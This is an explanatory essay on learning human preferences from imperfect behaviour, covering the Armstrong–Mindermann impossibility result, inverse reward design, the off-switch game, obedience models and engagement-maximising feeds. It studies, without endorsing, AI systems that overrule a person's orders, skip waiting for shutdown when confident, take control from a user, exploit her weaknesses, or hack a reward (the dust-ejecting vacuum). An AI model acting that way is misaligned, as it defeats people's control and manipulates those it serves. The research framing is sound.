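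Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the sensible reading is longer than the extreme ones, and they give informal arguments for this. A sensible reading has to specify how large her mistake is in every situation, whereas the extreme readings imply that she never makes one or always makes the largest possible. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible reading would have to separate each person's taste for chocolate from the effect of the number. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and within them, and the same person's view can change with the order of the questions.

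These arguments show that the sensible reading is complicated, but her table is complicated too. The shortest program for the table might first compute something like her values and her biases. The extreme readings would then have to contain the sensible one plus a few lines, so a strict preference for the shortest program would find the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's main evidence against this is that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to values despite centuries of trying, which is suggestive but not proof. Even if they are wrong, a machine's whole understanding of her values would depend on a difference of a few lines of code.

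| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour, given some planner | Theorem |
| Whatever the machine does, its regret could be half the maximum | Theorem |
| The extreme readings are almost as short as the shortest pair | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| Reversing both signs barely changes the length | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| The sensible reading is much longer than the extreme ones | Conjecture |

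Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the extreme readings remain simple when the measure counts running time as well as length, although for two of the three the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Limiting only the planner's length, or only the reward function's, still allows at least one extreme reading. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses one extreme reading for half of all situations and another for the rest could still meet this requirement.

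### Choosing a different programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible reading of the cake-eater and everything else takes millions of characters. Choosing the shortest program would then give the right answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede this. Their results cover languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or picking the option with the highest number, and they leave open the problem of what makes a language reasonable. But the objection does not refute the result, because whoever designed the special language would already need to know which reading was sensible, and the design would therefore be a normative assumption.

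### Looking inside the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, so evidence about what goes on in their heads might distinguish between interpretations that fit the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls with a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently.

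Alice may want Bob's money and have judged her chances from the cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, we could check which explanation is right. In the first case, the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half. In the second, it would estimate her chance from Bob's manner and call if it is below a half.

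This avoids the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. But it works because the program's variables have accurate names, such as "chance of winning", and neurons have no such labels.

Even an agent's complete program can leave it unclear what the agent wants. Armstrong describes an agent whose entire behavior is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and then change back. The switch might override what the agent wants, free it to do what it wants, or change what it wants.

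In a discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, an essay in which Armstrong develops the poker example, one commenter raises a related difficulty. When the cake-eater imagines how her sister would feel about the cake, her brain contains likes and dislikes that aren't hers, and a scientist reading her brain needs a rule for leaving them out. Armstrong agrees that his approach makes the normative assumption that the judgements of better and worse in a person's own mental models correspond to her preferences. So brain data could settle what behaviour leaves open, but only with such an assumption.

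The premise could be fairly short. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a small program that searches an agent's code for a part that scores histories and a part that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds both, it returns the scoring part as the reward function, which may be far longer than the search program. It would find nothing in a human brain, so the version for people would have to be longer.

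### What people agree on

People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Most can tell that someone is angry, or that drink has impaired a friend's judgement. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so it might seem to prove too much.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people manage this because they share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong therefore calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A machine could borrow the assumptions people already use. A commenter points out that working out how people read each other's minds also means using behaviour or brains to infer something hidden. Armstrong accepts that this is no easier than finding preferences directly, but thinks both can be done.

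Another commenter on Armstrong's essay about the buttons argues that a few obvious examples would be enough. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, so he thinks we can discard any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong answers that any one bad theory is easy to rule out, but a great many would remain, and adding enough examples to rule them all out would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. Neither of them could show how many examples it would take.

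Both this commenter's examples and people's general agreement supply normative assumptions. It is obvious that the sandwich was not a mistake, but this is still an assumption. People agree much less about the cases that matter most here. Nearly everyone would say the man with the knife wanted a sandwich, but they might well disagree about whether an adult who eats cake most evenings is making a mistake.

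General agreement may also be suited to a different purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with attributing preferences in order to satisfy them. A description of the cake-eater that is useful to the baker may be of little use to the cake-eater's shopping assistant.

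### What a language model has read

Language models are trained on text containing a huge number of human judgements about temptation, regret and bias. A chatbot given a description of the cake-eater could probably identify her problem, so it may be unnecessary for anyone to write the assumptions down.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers this possibility. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the system learns from these labels how to use everything else people have written. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system that already understands human concepts might need only one instruction, to treat a given collection of psychology research as roughly true. Asked whether this would lead a system to the right assumptions, the essay's author says no, but expects it to come much closer than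 other approaches.

The theorem still applies to a system that learns from text alone, because writing is also behaviour. A system could predict every sentence of a psychology paper and treat each one as something the author wrote to get a result, much as a listener might discount a dishonest politician's speech. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that a few labels can't separate them. The system forms its own category of "preference", which matches ours on the labelled examples and goes wrong elsewhere. Greater intelligence would not fix this, because the categories themselves are poorly defined.

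Horter and colleagues have tried something close to the optimistic scenario. They ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each rating, then set the rationality parameter for that rating to

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $D$ is the model's estimate, $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which ratings start to lose influence, and $k$ sets how sharply they lose it. Under the usual method, no positive $\beta$ could reverse the cake-eater's learned ranking, but here $\beta$ can differ between the times she chooses cake and the times she chooses fruit.

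Suppose a rater picks cake over fruit 80 times in 100, and the language model assigns a 0.9 probability of bias to those choices and 0.1 to the other 20. With $k$ at 10 and $\theta$ at 0.5, $\beta$ is about 0.02 for the cake choices and 0.98 for the fruit choices. The learned advantage of cake falls from 1.39 to about −3.3, so fruit ranks higher. If the two probabilities were swapped, cake's advantage would rise to about 6.1. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the language model's bias estimates determine which option ranks higher.

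Getting it the wrong way round is a practical problem too. Horter and colleagues found that their detector's accuracy varied between kinds of bias, so they used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find where its judgements pointed in the wrong direction, and reversed them there. They tested the method on questions that have a correct or least biased answer, such as problems in probability. The cake-eater's choice has no such answer, so her case needs a normative assumption. A language model can supply one, drawn from its training text and its developers' choices. This can be very useful, but it doesn't show that the theorem is wrong.

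### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong has proposed deliberately building in the assumptions. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the right assumptions and the method for combining the results.

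The method starts with what he calls *partial preferences*. A person has one when they imagine two situations that differ in one respect and feel that one is better. Examples are "Cake would be nicer than fruit" and "I'd feel better tomorrow if I had the fruit". People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their preferences, such as "I don't want cravings to run my evenings". According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the system sorts all of these by level and combines them from the top down, so that the higher levels affect how it handles the lower ones.

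Suppose, for example, that her wish for cake has a strength of 5 and her wish to feel better tomorrow has a strength of 4. On these numbers alone, the system would choose cake. But if it first applies her meta-preference about cravings, and this halves the weight of the wish for cake, it would choose fruit, by 4 to 2.5. Armstrong is reluctant to discard any partial preference entirely, even one that a person's meta-preferences reject, because he fears there would be no clear place to stop discarding them. Her wish for cake therefore keeps some weight, and it could win on an evening when how she feels the next day matters little.

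The result depends on the weights. If the meta-preference reduced the wish for cake by only a tenth, to 4.5, she would get the cake. Measuring such strengths in a real brain is far beyond current neuroscience. The commenter who raised the problem of imagined likes and dislikes thought most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to do it within ten years, though he was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other. Philosophers also dispute whether meta-preferences should have authority over cravings, as they do in this method.

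A system could also assume that human values have a rational structure, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues. It could then infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. If it knew that the cake-eater valued her health, for example, it might infer that she valued eating fruit. It is hard to say how much the system should infer, because akrasia shows that people's actions, at least, do not always follow from their values.

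### Knowing the weakness but not the values

A system that has only partly solved this problem could be worse than one that has learned nothing. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's weaknesses than their values. A system that knows only what people value can influence them only by offering something they want, while one that knows only their weaknesses has to exploit those weaknesses to influence them.

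They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, and another five describe which tricks work on her, such as cliffhangers. Each video has ten matching numbers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her tastes, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between the video's tricks and her weaknesses, the probability that she finishes it is

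$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

Watching is worth $10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$ to her, compared with zero for doing something else. The tricks are worth nothing.

For example, a good documentary with a $\Delta_R^2$ of 0.05 and a $\Delta_p^2$ of 0.6 is worth 5 to her, and she finishes it 52 per cent of the time. A cliffhanger video with values of 0.15 and 0.1 is worth −5 to her, but she finishes it 78 per cent of the time. A recommender that maximises her chance of finishing will choose the cliffhanger.

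In Gorman and Armstrong's results, averaged over 150 simulated users, a recommender given both the users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos but left them worse off, at around −2.4. A recommender with the same information that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46 per cent, but left them better off by about 3. Recommenders that started with only tastes or only weaknesses were equally successful at getting people to watch. The one given tastes did the least harm at first but became more harmful as it learned users' weaknesses, while the one given weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could and became less harmful as it learned users' tastes.

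Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of weaknesses is the more dangerous kind, no matter how powerful the system is. One simulation is weak support for such a general claim, especially since they decided in advance that the tricks would have no value. The recommender's goal also mattered a lot. When the recommender had full knowledge of the user, changing its goal turned a loss of 2.4 into a gain of 3. Every recommender that aimed only at completed videos left people worse off, including the one that started with knowledge of their tastes.

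The argument is more worrying for systems still in development. Since nobody can write down all the normative assumptions in advance, developers will have to try some, see what the system does, and correct them. During that process, the system gets better at predicting people, and so at influencing them, before it has an accurate model of what they want.

Even the right reward function might not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine whose only goal is to maximise the cake-eater's true rewards gains by taking control away from her, or by altering her so that she always chooses fruit. They add that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination, which most people would say is missing here.

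Gorman and Armstrong recommend that systems learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases first and then deducing their values from behaviour. Evans and colleagues' learner cannot do this because it has to estimate values and biases together. A donut company could also use the learner's estimates of people's weakness to decide where to open its next shop.

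## Inverse reward design when the designer gives in to temptation

A person could give a machine a *proxy reward*, a reward function she writes to stand in for what she wants, instead of leaving the machine to work out her values from her behaviour. But people write these functions badly. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust may eject the dust so that it can collect it again.

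*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the proxy reward function the designer wrote as evidence about the intended reward, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. On this view, writing a reward function is a kind of choice and, like any other, needs a choice model.

### A robot that meets lava

Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She writes its reward function with only dirt and grass in mind. The robot later comes across lava, which the function doesn't penalise, so it would drive through the lava if it followed the function literally.

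Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to pick proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. If $w^*$ stands for the weights in the true reward function, $\tilde w$ for the weights in the proxy and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ describes what a robot pursuing the proxy would do in training, such as how many squares of dirt and grass it would cross on average. Multiplying these counts by the true weights gives the true value of that behaviour. This is noisy rationality again, with $\beta$ as the rationality parameter, but the options are now whole reward functions. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the true weights is

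$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the top line over every proxy that Alice could have written. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of them. One shortcut is to sample some proxies. Another is to pretend that Alice demonstrated the behaviour her proxy produces in training, and to run inverse reinforcement learning on these imaginary demonstrations. A higher $\beta$ then means more demonstrations.

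The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever proxy reward Alice writes. A true reward that heavily penalises lava therefore explains that proxy exactly as well as one that ignores lava, and the robot's belief about lava does not change.

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10, each step subtracts 1, and the robot can take four steps across the lava or eight steps round it. If it assigns a 10 per cent probability to the lava subtracting a further 10 and otherwise thinks it harmless, crossing gives an average reward of 5 and going round gives 2, so a robot that maximised its average reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample reward functions from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. In the worst case, crossing gives −4 and going round still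 gives 2, so the robot goes round.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The experiments measured how often the robot touched the lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no good information about its reward value. In another, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on lava one sensor read "target" and the other "grass". A robot that took its proxy reward literally could go to the lava as if it were the target. With inverse reward design, the robot could not tell which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to the square that both sensors identified as the target. The method reliably avoided lava in these simple versions.

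Two harder versions had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked well when the proxy was a function of the raw measurements. Both the cautious robot and the literal one did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a reward function based on the raw measurements.

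The same caution that keeps a robot away from unfamiliar lava will also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. Collecting more proxies can also reduce the uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and treats them all as evidence about one true reward.

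### Five nights of one more episode

Inverse reward design corrects failures that arise in situations the designer did not foresee, but someone who gives in to temptation may have foreseen the situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer's errors are random and leave "systematic biased errors from the designer" to future work. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still assumes that the designer's proxy reward leads to approximately optimal behaviour in training.

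An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Each night, a woman sets her assistant to favour either sleep or one more episode of a series. Under hypothesis S, sleep is worth 2 to her and the episode 1, and under hypothesis E the values are reversed. The assistant starts with equal probabilities for S and E and a $\beta$ of 1.

If her errors are random, she chooses the episode setting with probability $e^2/(e^2+e) \approx 0.73$ under E and 0.27 under S. Choosing it once therefore raises the probability of E to 0.73. Each further choice of it multiplies the odds of E by 2.72, so after five such choices the probability is 0.993.

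Now suppose that on nine nights in ten, temptation makes her choose the episode whatever she values. On the remaining nights she chooses as before. The probability of an episode setting is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.973 under E and 0.927 under S, so each episode setting multiplies the odds of E over S by only 1.05.

| Settings | Probability of E if errors are random | Probability of E if temptation governs nine nights in ten |
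|---|---|---|
| One episode | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Five episodes | 0.993 | 0.56 |
| Four episodes, one sleep | 0.95 | 0.31 |

After five episode settings, the corrected model still gives E a slightly higher probability than S, so it doesn't show that she would rather sleep. It mainly shows that these settings provide almost no evidence. It would take 103 of them in a row to reach the confidence that the uncorrected model reached in five. A night on which she chooses sleep is much more informative, because temptation never produces that setting. One such night in five is enough to make S more likely than E, much as one long detour outweighed two donut lunches.

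The assistant also has to know how often temptation influences the setting. A woman who values sleep but is influenced by temptation on 90 per cent of nights will choose the sleep setting 7.3 per cent of the time. A woman who values the episode and is influenced by temptation on 73 per cent of nights will choose it equally often. If the assistant has to learn the rate of temptation from the same settings, it cannot tell these two women apart, however many nights it observes.

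Inverse reward design cannot represent the possibility that temptation distorted the designer's choice. Its uncertainty covers things that were missing from the training environment, such as lava, but sleep and TV episodes are present every night. Each repeated setting therefore makes its estimate of the trade-off between them more certain, even though temptation distorts that trade-off.

A more recent method has a similar weakness. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system to do well under a set of plausible proxies, instead of a single one, that are all sufficiently correlated with the true reward. If the woman values sleep, a proxy that puts the episode first has a correlation of −1 with her true reward over these two options, so it falls outside the set.

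### A setting made at noon

Suppose she also sets the assistant once at noon, when the series is not tempting her, and chooses sleep. If her only errors at noon are random, this one setting raises the probability of S from 0.44, its value after the five nights, to 0.68.

But the assistant's designer has to decide that she judges well at noon. Another designer might think that at noon she says what a sensible person ought to say, and that only at night does she know how much she enjoys the series. If this designer assumes that a wish to seem sensible determines nine in ten of her noon settings, and that her errors at night are random, the same six settings give E a probability of 0.993. Both designers use Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in a normative assumption about when she makes mistakes.

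People sometimes indicate which of their settings they regard as lapses. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied logs from more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a system that helps people spend less time online. Users typically started with demanding interventions and slipped into easier ones over time. Yet they tended not to save the easier setting, and told HabitLab to ask again on their next visit. This suggests that they meant to return to a stricter setting, though an assistant that only counted settings would conclude that they wanted the easy one. They may have been as naive about returning as Ann was about exercising, but their reluctance to save the easier setting is still evidence about which one they endorsed.

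### Who controls the off switch?

So far the assistant has only interpreted settings, but an *assistance game* also models what it does next. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows. The assistant starts out uncertain about this function and learns about it from the person's actions. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used small grids and about ten or fewer possible reward functions, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$.

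The best-known example concerns whether a machine will let a person turn it off. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to a person. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either allows the plan or switches the robot off. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

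$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows a plan worth $U$.

If she is rational, she allows exactly the plans that are good for her, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain what the plan is worth, it has nothing to learn from her, and waiting is optimal only if she is rational.

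Suppose the assistant's plan is to end the evening's viewing at midnight. This is worth 1 to the woman under S and −1 under E. On a night when temptation governs her, she switches the assistant off whatever she values. The formula then gives the range of beliefs for which the assistant should wait:

| How she uses the switch | Assistant waits if its probability of S is |
|---|---|
| Rationally | Anything between 0 and 100% |
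| With random errors, β = 1 | Between 27% and 73% |
| Under temptation nine nights in ten | Between 27% and 51% |

If the probability of S is below the range, the assistant drops the plan, and if it is above the range, the assistant ends the viewing without asking her. After five episode settings, an assistant that allows for temptation gives S a probability of 44 per cent, so it waits. If it then trusts the one noon setting, the probability rises to 68 per cent and it starts to overrule her. An assistant that assumes random errors gives S less than 1 per cent after the five nights and drops the plan.

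Temptation can leave the assistant with no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot with normally distributed beliefs about $U$, waiting can be optimal only if the person becomes more likely, on average, to allow a plan as its true value rises. Random errors satisfy this condition, but temptation can violate it. Suppose the woman most needs sleep when she is exhausted, and exhaustion also makes her more likely to reach for the switch. If she stops the assistant on 90 per cent of the nights when the plan would help her and on 50 per cent of the others, waiting is never its best choice, whatever it believes about $U$.

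Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Their model represents the toddler and the woman on the sofa in the same way, as people whose use of the switch is a poor guide to what is good for them. The model gives no value to her deciding how to spend her evening. Anyone who thinks an adult is entitled to choose a bad night's sleep has to add that entitlement to the reward function or impose it as a separate rule.

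Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants makes it defer to the person more often but also makes it less useful to them. This loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Obeying someone who errs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and can choose whether to obey. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is rational. Otherwise, a robot that infers her preferences can serve her better than one that always obeys. The worse her decisions, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, though the robot learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence of her preferences. If its estimate of those preferences converges on the truth, it eventually follows her orders only when they are the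 best ones.

That condition matters a great deal. Suppose an assistant assumes that the woman's errors are random and has seen her order five episodes. On the sixth night she resists the temptation and orders it to let her sleep. The assistant's probability for E falls only from 0.993 to 0.982, so it treats her one success as a slip and plays the episode, whereas a machine that simply obeyed would have let her sleep.

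Milli and colleagues examine several ways a robot's model of a person can be wrong. If the robot picks the preferences that make her orders most likely, assuming the wrong noise level does no harm, just as it didn't change the cake-eater's learned ranking. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often than it should but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards including more features.

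They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks whether it would have followed each order had it been the first it received. If it often would not, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should go on obeying. This test would not detect the woman's temptation, because E makes every episode order look sensible and S does the same for every sleep order.

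Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people "are not truly noisily rational" and advise that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. The sixth night supports this advice. An obedient robot gives the woman too many episodes, but it doesn't stop her from going to bed when she manages to choose it.

Still, some people want help because they can't trust their own orders. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) discuss systems run by *fiduciaries*, such as doctors and investment advisers, who have a legal duty of loyalty and care to the people they serve. Under the obedience model of loyalty, a fiduciary follows the person's directions, while under the best-interests model the fiduciary has more discretion to act for her good. Benthall and Shekman point out that someone may want a fiduciary precisely when she can't act in her own best interest.

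They suggest that a system could learn a person's reward function while assuming one level of patience, then make recommendations as if she were more patient. Skalse and Abate's gym theorems show that changing the discounting after learning the rewards is risky. It is less dangerous if the system only makes recommendations than if it acts for her, for example by turning off the television, because she can ignore mistaken advice to go to bed.

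### When the person knows less, or wants two things

A machine can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine does. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is meant for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

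| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. Having the assistant run old code without asking and wait only with new code raises the average to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. So if an assistant overrules the woman at midnight, she may find it hard to tell whether it is allowing for her weakness or acting on something she doesn't know.

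Alternatively, the designer may have no single ranking to get wrong. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who cares about two things, such as enjoyment and health, and weighs them slightly differently each time she chooses. If a robot models her as having one fixed ranking, her choices look erratic, especially when the two goals conflict. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting her say that she can't compare the options, instead of forcing her to pick one.

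This model describes wavering better than temptation. The weights vary around the ones the woman intends to use, so she more often chooses the option her intended weights favour. If she picks the episode on most nights, the model implies that she meant to. To describe temptation, it would need weights that shift towards enjoyment every evening, and someone would have to specify that the evening weights are the wrong ones.

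In simulations, Benavoli and colleagues gave a robot 30 noisy preferences from each of 1,000 imaginary people. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of what a person wanted never deferred to that person, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. This supports the off-switch result, but the people in these simulations made only random errors.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. This is why an episode setting multiplied the odds by 2.72 under one policy and by 1.05 under the other.

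*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preference can differ from round to round, and measures how well she and the assistant do together by the rewards they receive. If the woman prefers the episode at midnight, an assistant that plays it has succeeded in that round. Playing it would count as a failure only if the midnight round were scored by her noon preference.

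Benavoli and colleagues also propose a rule that limits what an assistant may do, however confident it becomes. The assistant must give a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other goal, so no benefit from the task can justify ignoring it. When they extend the rule to an assistant that can defer, they assume that people make errors about the task but not about shutdown, because the instruction is simple enough to understand. The woman on the sofa fully understands the instruction and still presses the switch against her own judgement. The rule would leave her in control of the assistant, but on most nights she would shut it down to watch another episode.

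## A social media feed that people use more than they want to

A social media company usually has to infer what its users want from their behaviour alone, such as what they click and how long they stay, and its software shows them more of whatever keeps them there. Many users regret the time they spend. One explanation is that companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead considers a company that only wants to make its users happy, and shows that such a company can still make them worse off by mistaking what they do for what they want.

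They start with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills it. He may be right, but she may also be hoping that he will put the bowl somewhere else. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he could have more safely assumed that she wanted more. A social media company is in the host's position, except that it can choose from an immense range of content, as if the host could engineer chips to be as hard to resist as possible.

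### One session in two parts

Fay opens a feed and sees one item after another. Kleinberg and colleagues divide her into an impulsive system and a reflective one, which they call system 1 and system 2, and they simply assume that the reflective system's preferences are her real ones. Four numbers describe her session:

- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive system. When it does, she moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
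- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested in seeing more. Once her interest runs out, further items are worth nothing to her.
- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item while her interest lasts.
- $W$ is her outside option, the value of spending the same time on something else.

Her interest lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each of these is worth $\bar v - W$ more to her than the alternative. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to her impulsive system. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs her $W$. If $S$ is the net value of the session and $T$ the number of items she sees, then

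$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first number would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both are zero.

Suppose that $W$ is 1 and $\bar v$ is 1.5. The company starts with the feed in the first row and tries two changes:

| Feed | p | q | Items she wanted | Items seen on impulse | Session length | Net value to her |
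|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.25 | 10.25 | 4.75 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.2 | 0.9273 | 13.75 | 0.25 | 14 | 6.6 |

Both changes lengthen her sessions to 14 items, but one makes her happier and the other takes away most of the benefit she got from the feed.

If $p$ were zero and items were always equally valuable, the company would be right to aim for longer sessions, because Fay would leave as soon as her interest ran out. But if items vary in value, sessions can get longer for a bad reason even when $p$ is zero. Twenty instructional videos may hold her attention for longer than ten better ones, because it takes her longer to learn what she came for. Ten videos worth 1.5 each give her a net value of 5, while twenty worth 1.2 each give her 4.

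Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer with less valuable items.

### Why people suddenly quit

Fay's reflective system decides whether to open the app, and in the model, it correctly predicts how an average session will go. As the company raises $p$ in the original feed, her sessions get longer and she gets less out of them. When $p$ reaches five sixths, she sees 15 items and the session is worth nothing to her. If $p$ rises any further, she stops using the app.

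Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only $p$, the $p$ that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. As long as her net value is positive, a slightly higher $p$ will lengthen her sessions, so they are longest just before she gives up the feed. The company sees its figures improve steadily until its most engaged users quit "cold turkey".

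Fay resembles the sophisticated gym-goer, who knows she won't exercise and so doesn't pay the fee. A naive user would expect to stop after ten items every time, so she would keep opening the app however high $p$ rose. The company would not even have her quitting as a warning.

### Chips, salad and A/B tests

A company can change $p$, $q$ and $\bar v$ only indirectly, through things it observes, such as the topics and lengths of the videos it recommends. Each change shifts the three hidden numbers together. The *content manifold* is Kleinberg and colleagues' name for the set of combinations that the available content can produce. Longer sessions go with happier users in some regions of the manifold, where the content resembles salad, and with unhappier users in others, where it resembles junk food.

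Suppose the most moreish posts are also the most enjoyable, so that $\bar v$ rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1, with $q$ still at 0.9. When $p$ is 0, Fay sees 10 items and gets a net value of 5. The best feed for her has a $p$ of about 0.68, which gives her 12 items and a net value of 9.7. Sessions are longest when $p$ is about 0.935, where she sees 24 items and gets a net value of zero. Removing everything moreish would therefore be a mistake, though a smaller one than making sessions as long as possible.

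Companies usually choose between versions of a feed with an *A/B test*, in which they show each version to a randomly chosen group and compare what the groups do. If sessions are longer with the new version, the random assignment shows that the new version caused the increase, but not whether the longer sessions were good for anyone. An A/B test of Fay's two 14-item feeds would end in a tie, and adding a million users would only make the tie more exact. Aiming for long sessions is nearly the best policy if nothing on the map is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, but an A/B test of session length can't establish that both conditions hold.

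### How much use do people regret in advance?

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much social media use comes from self-control problems. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and used a phone app to record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

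One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the end of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

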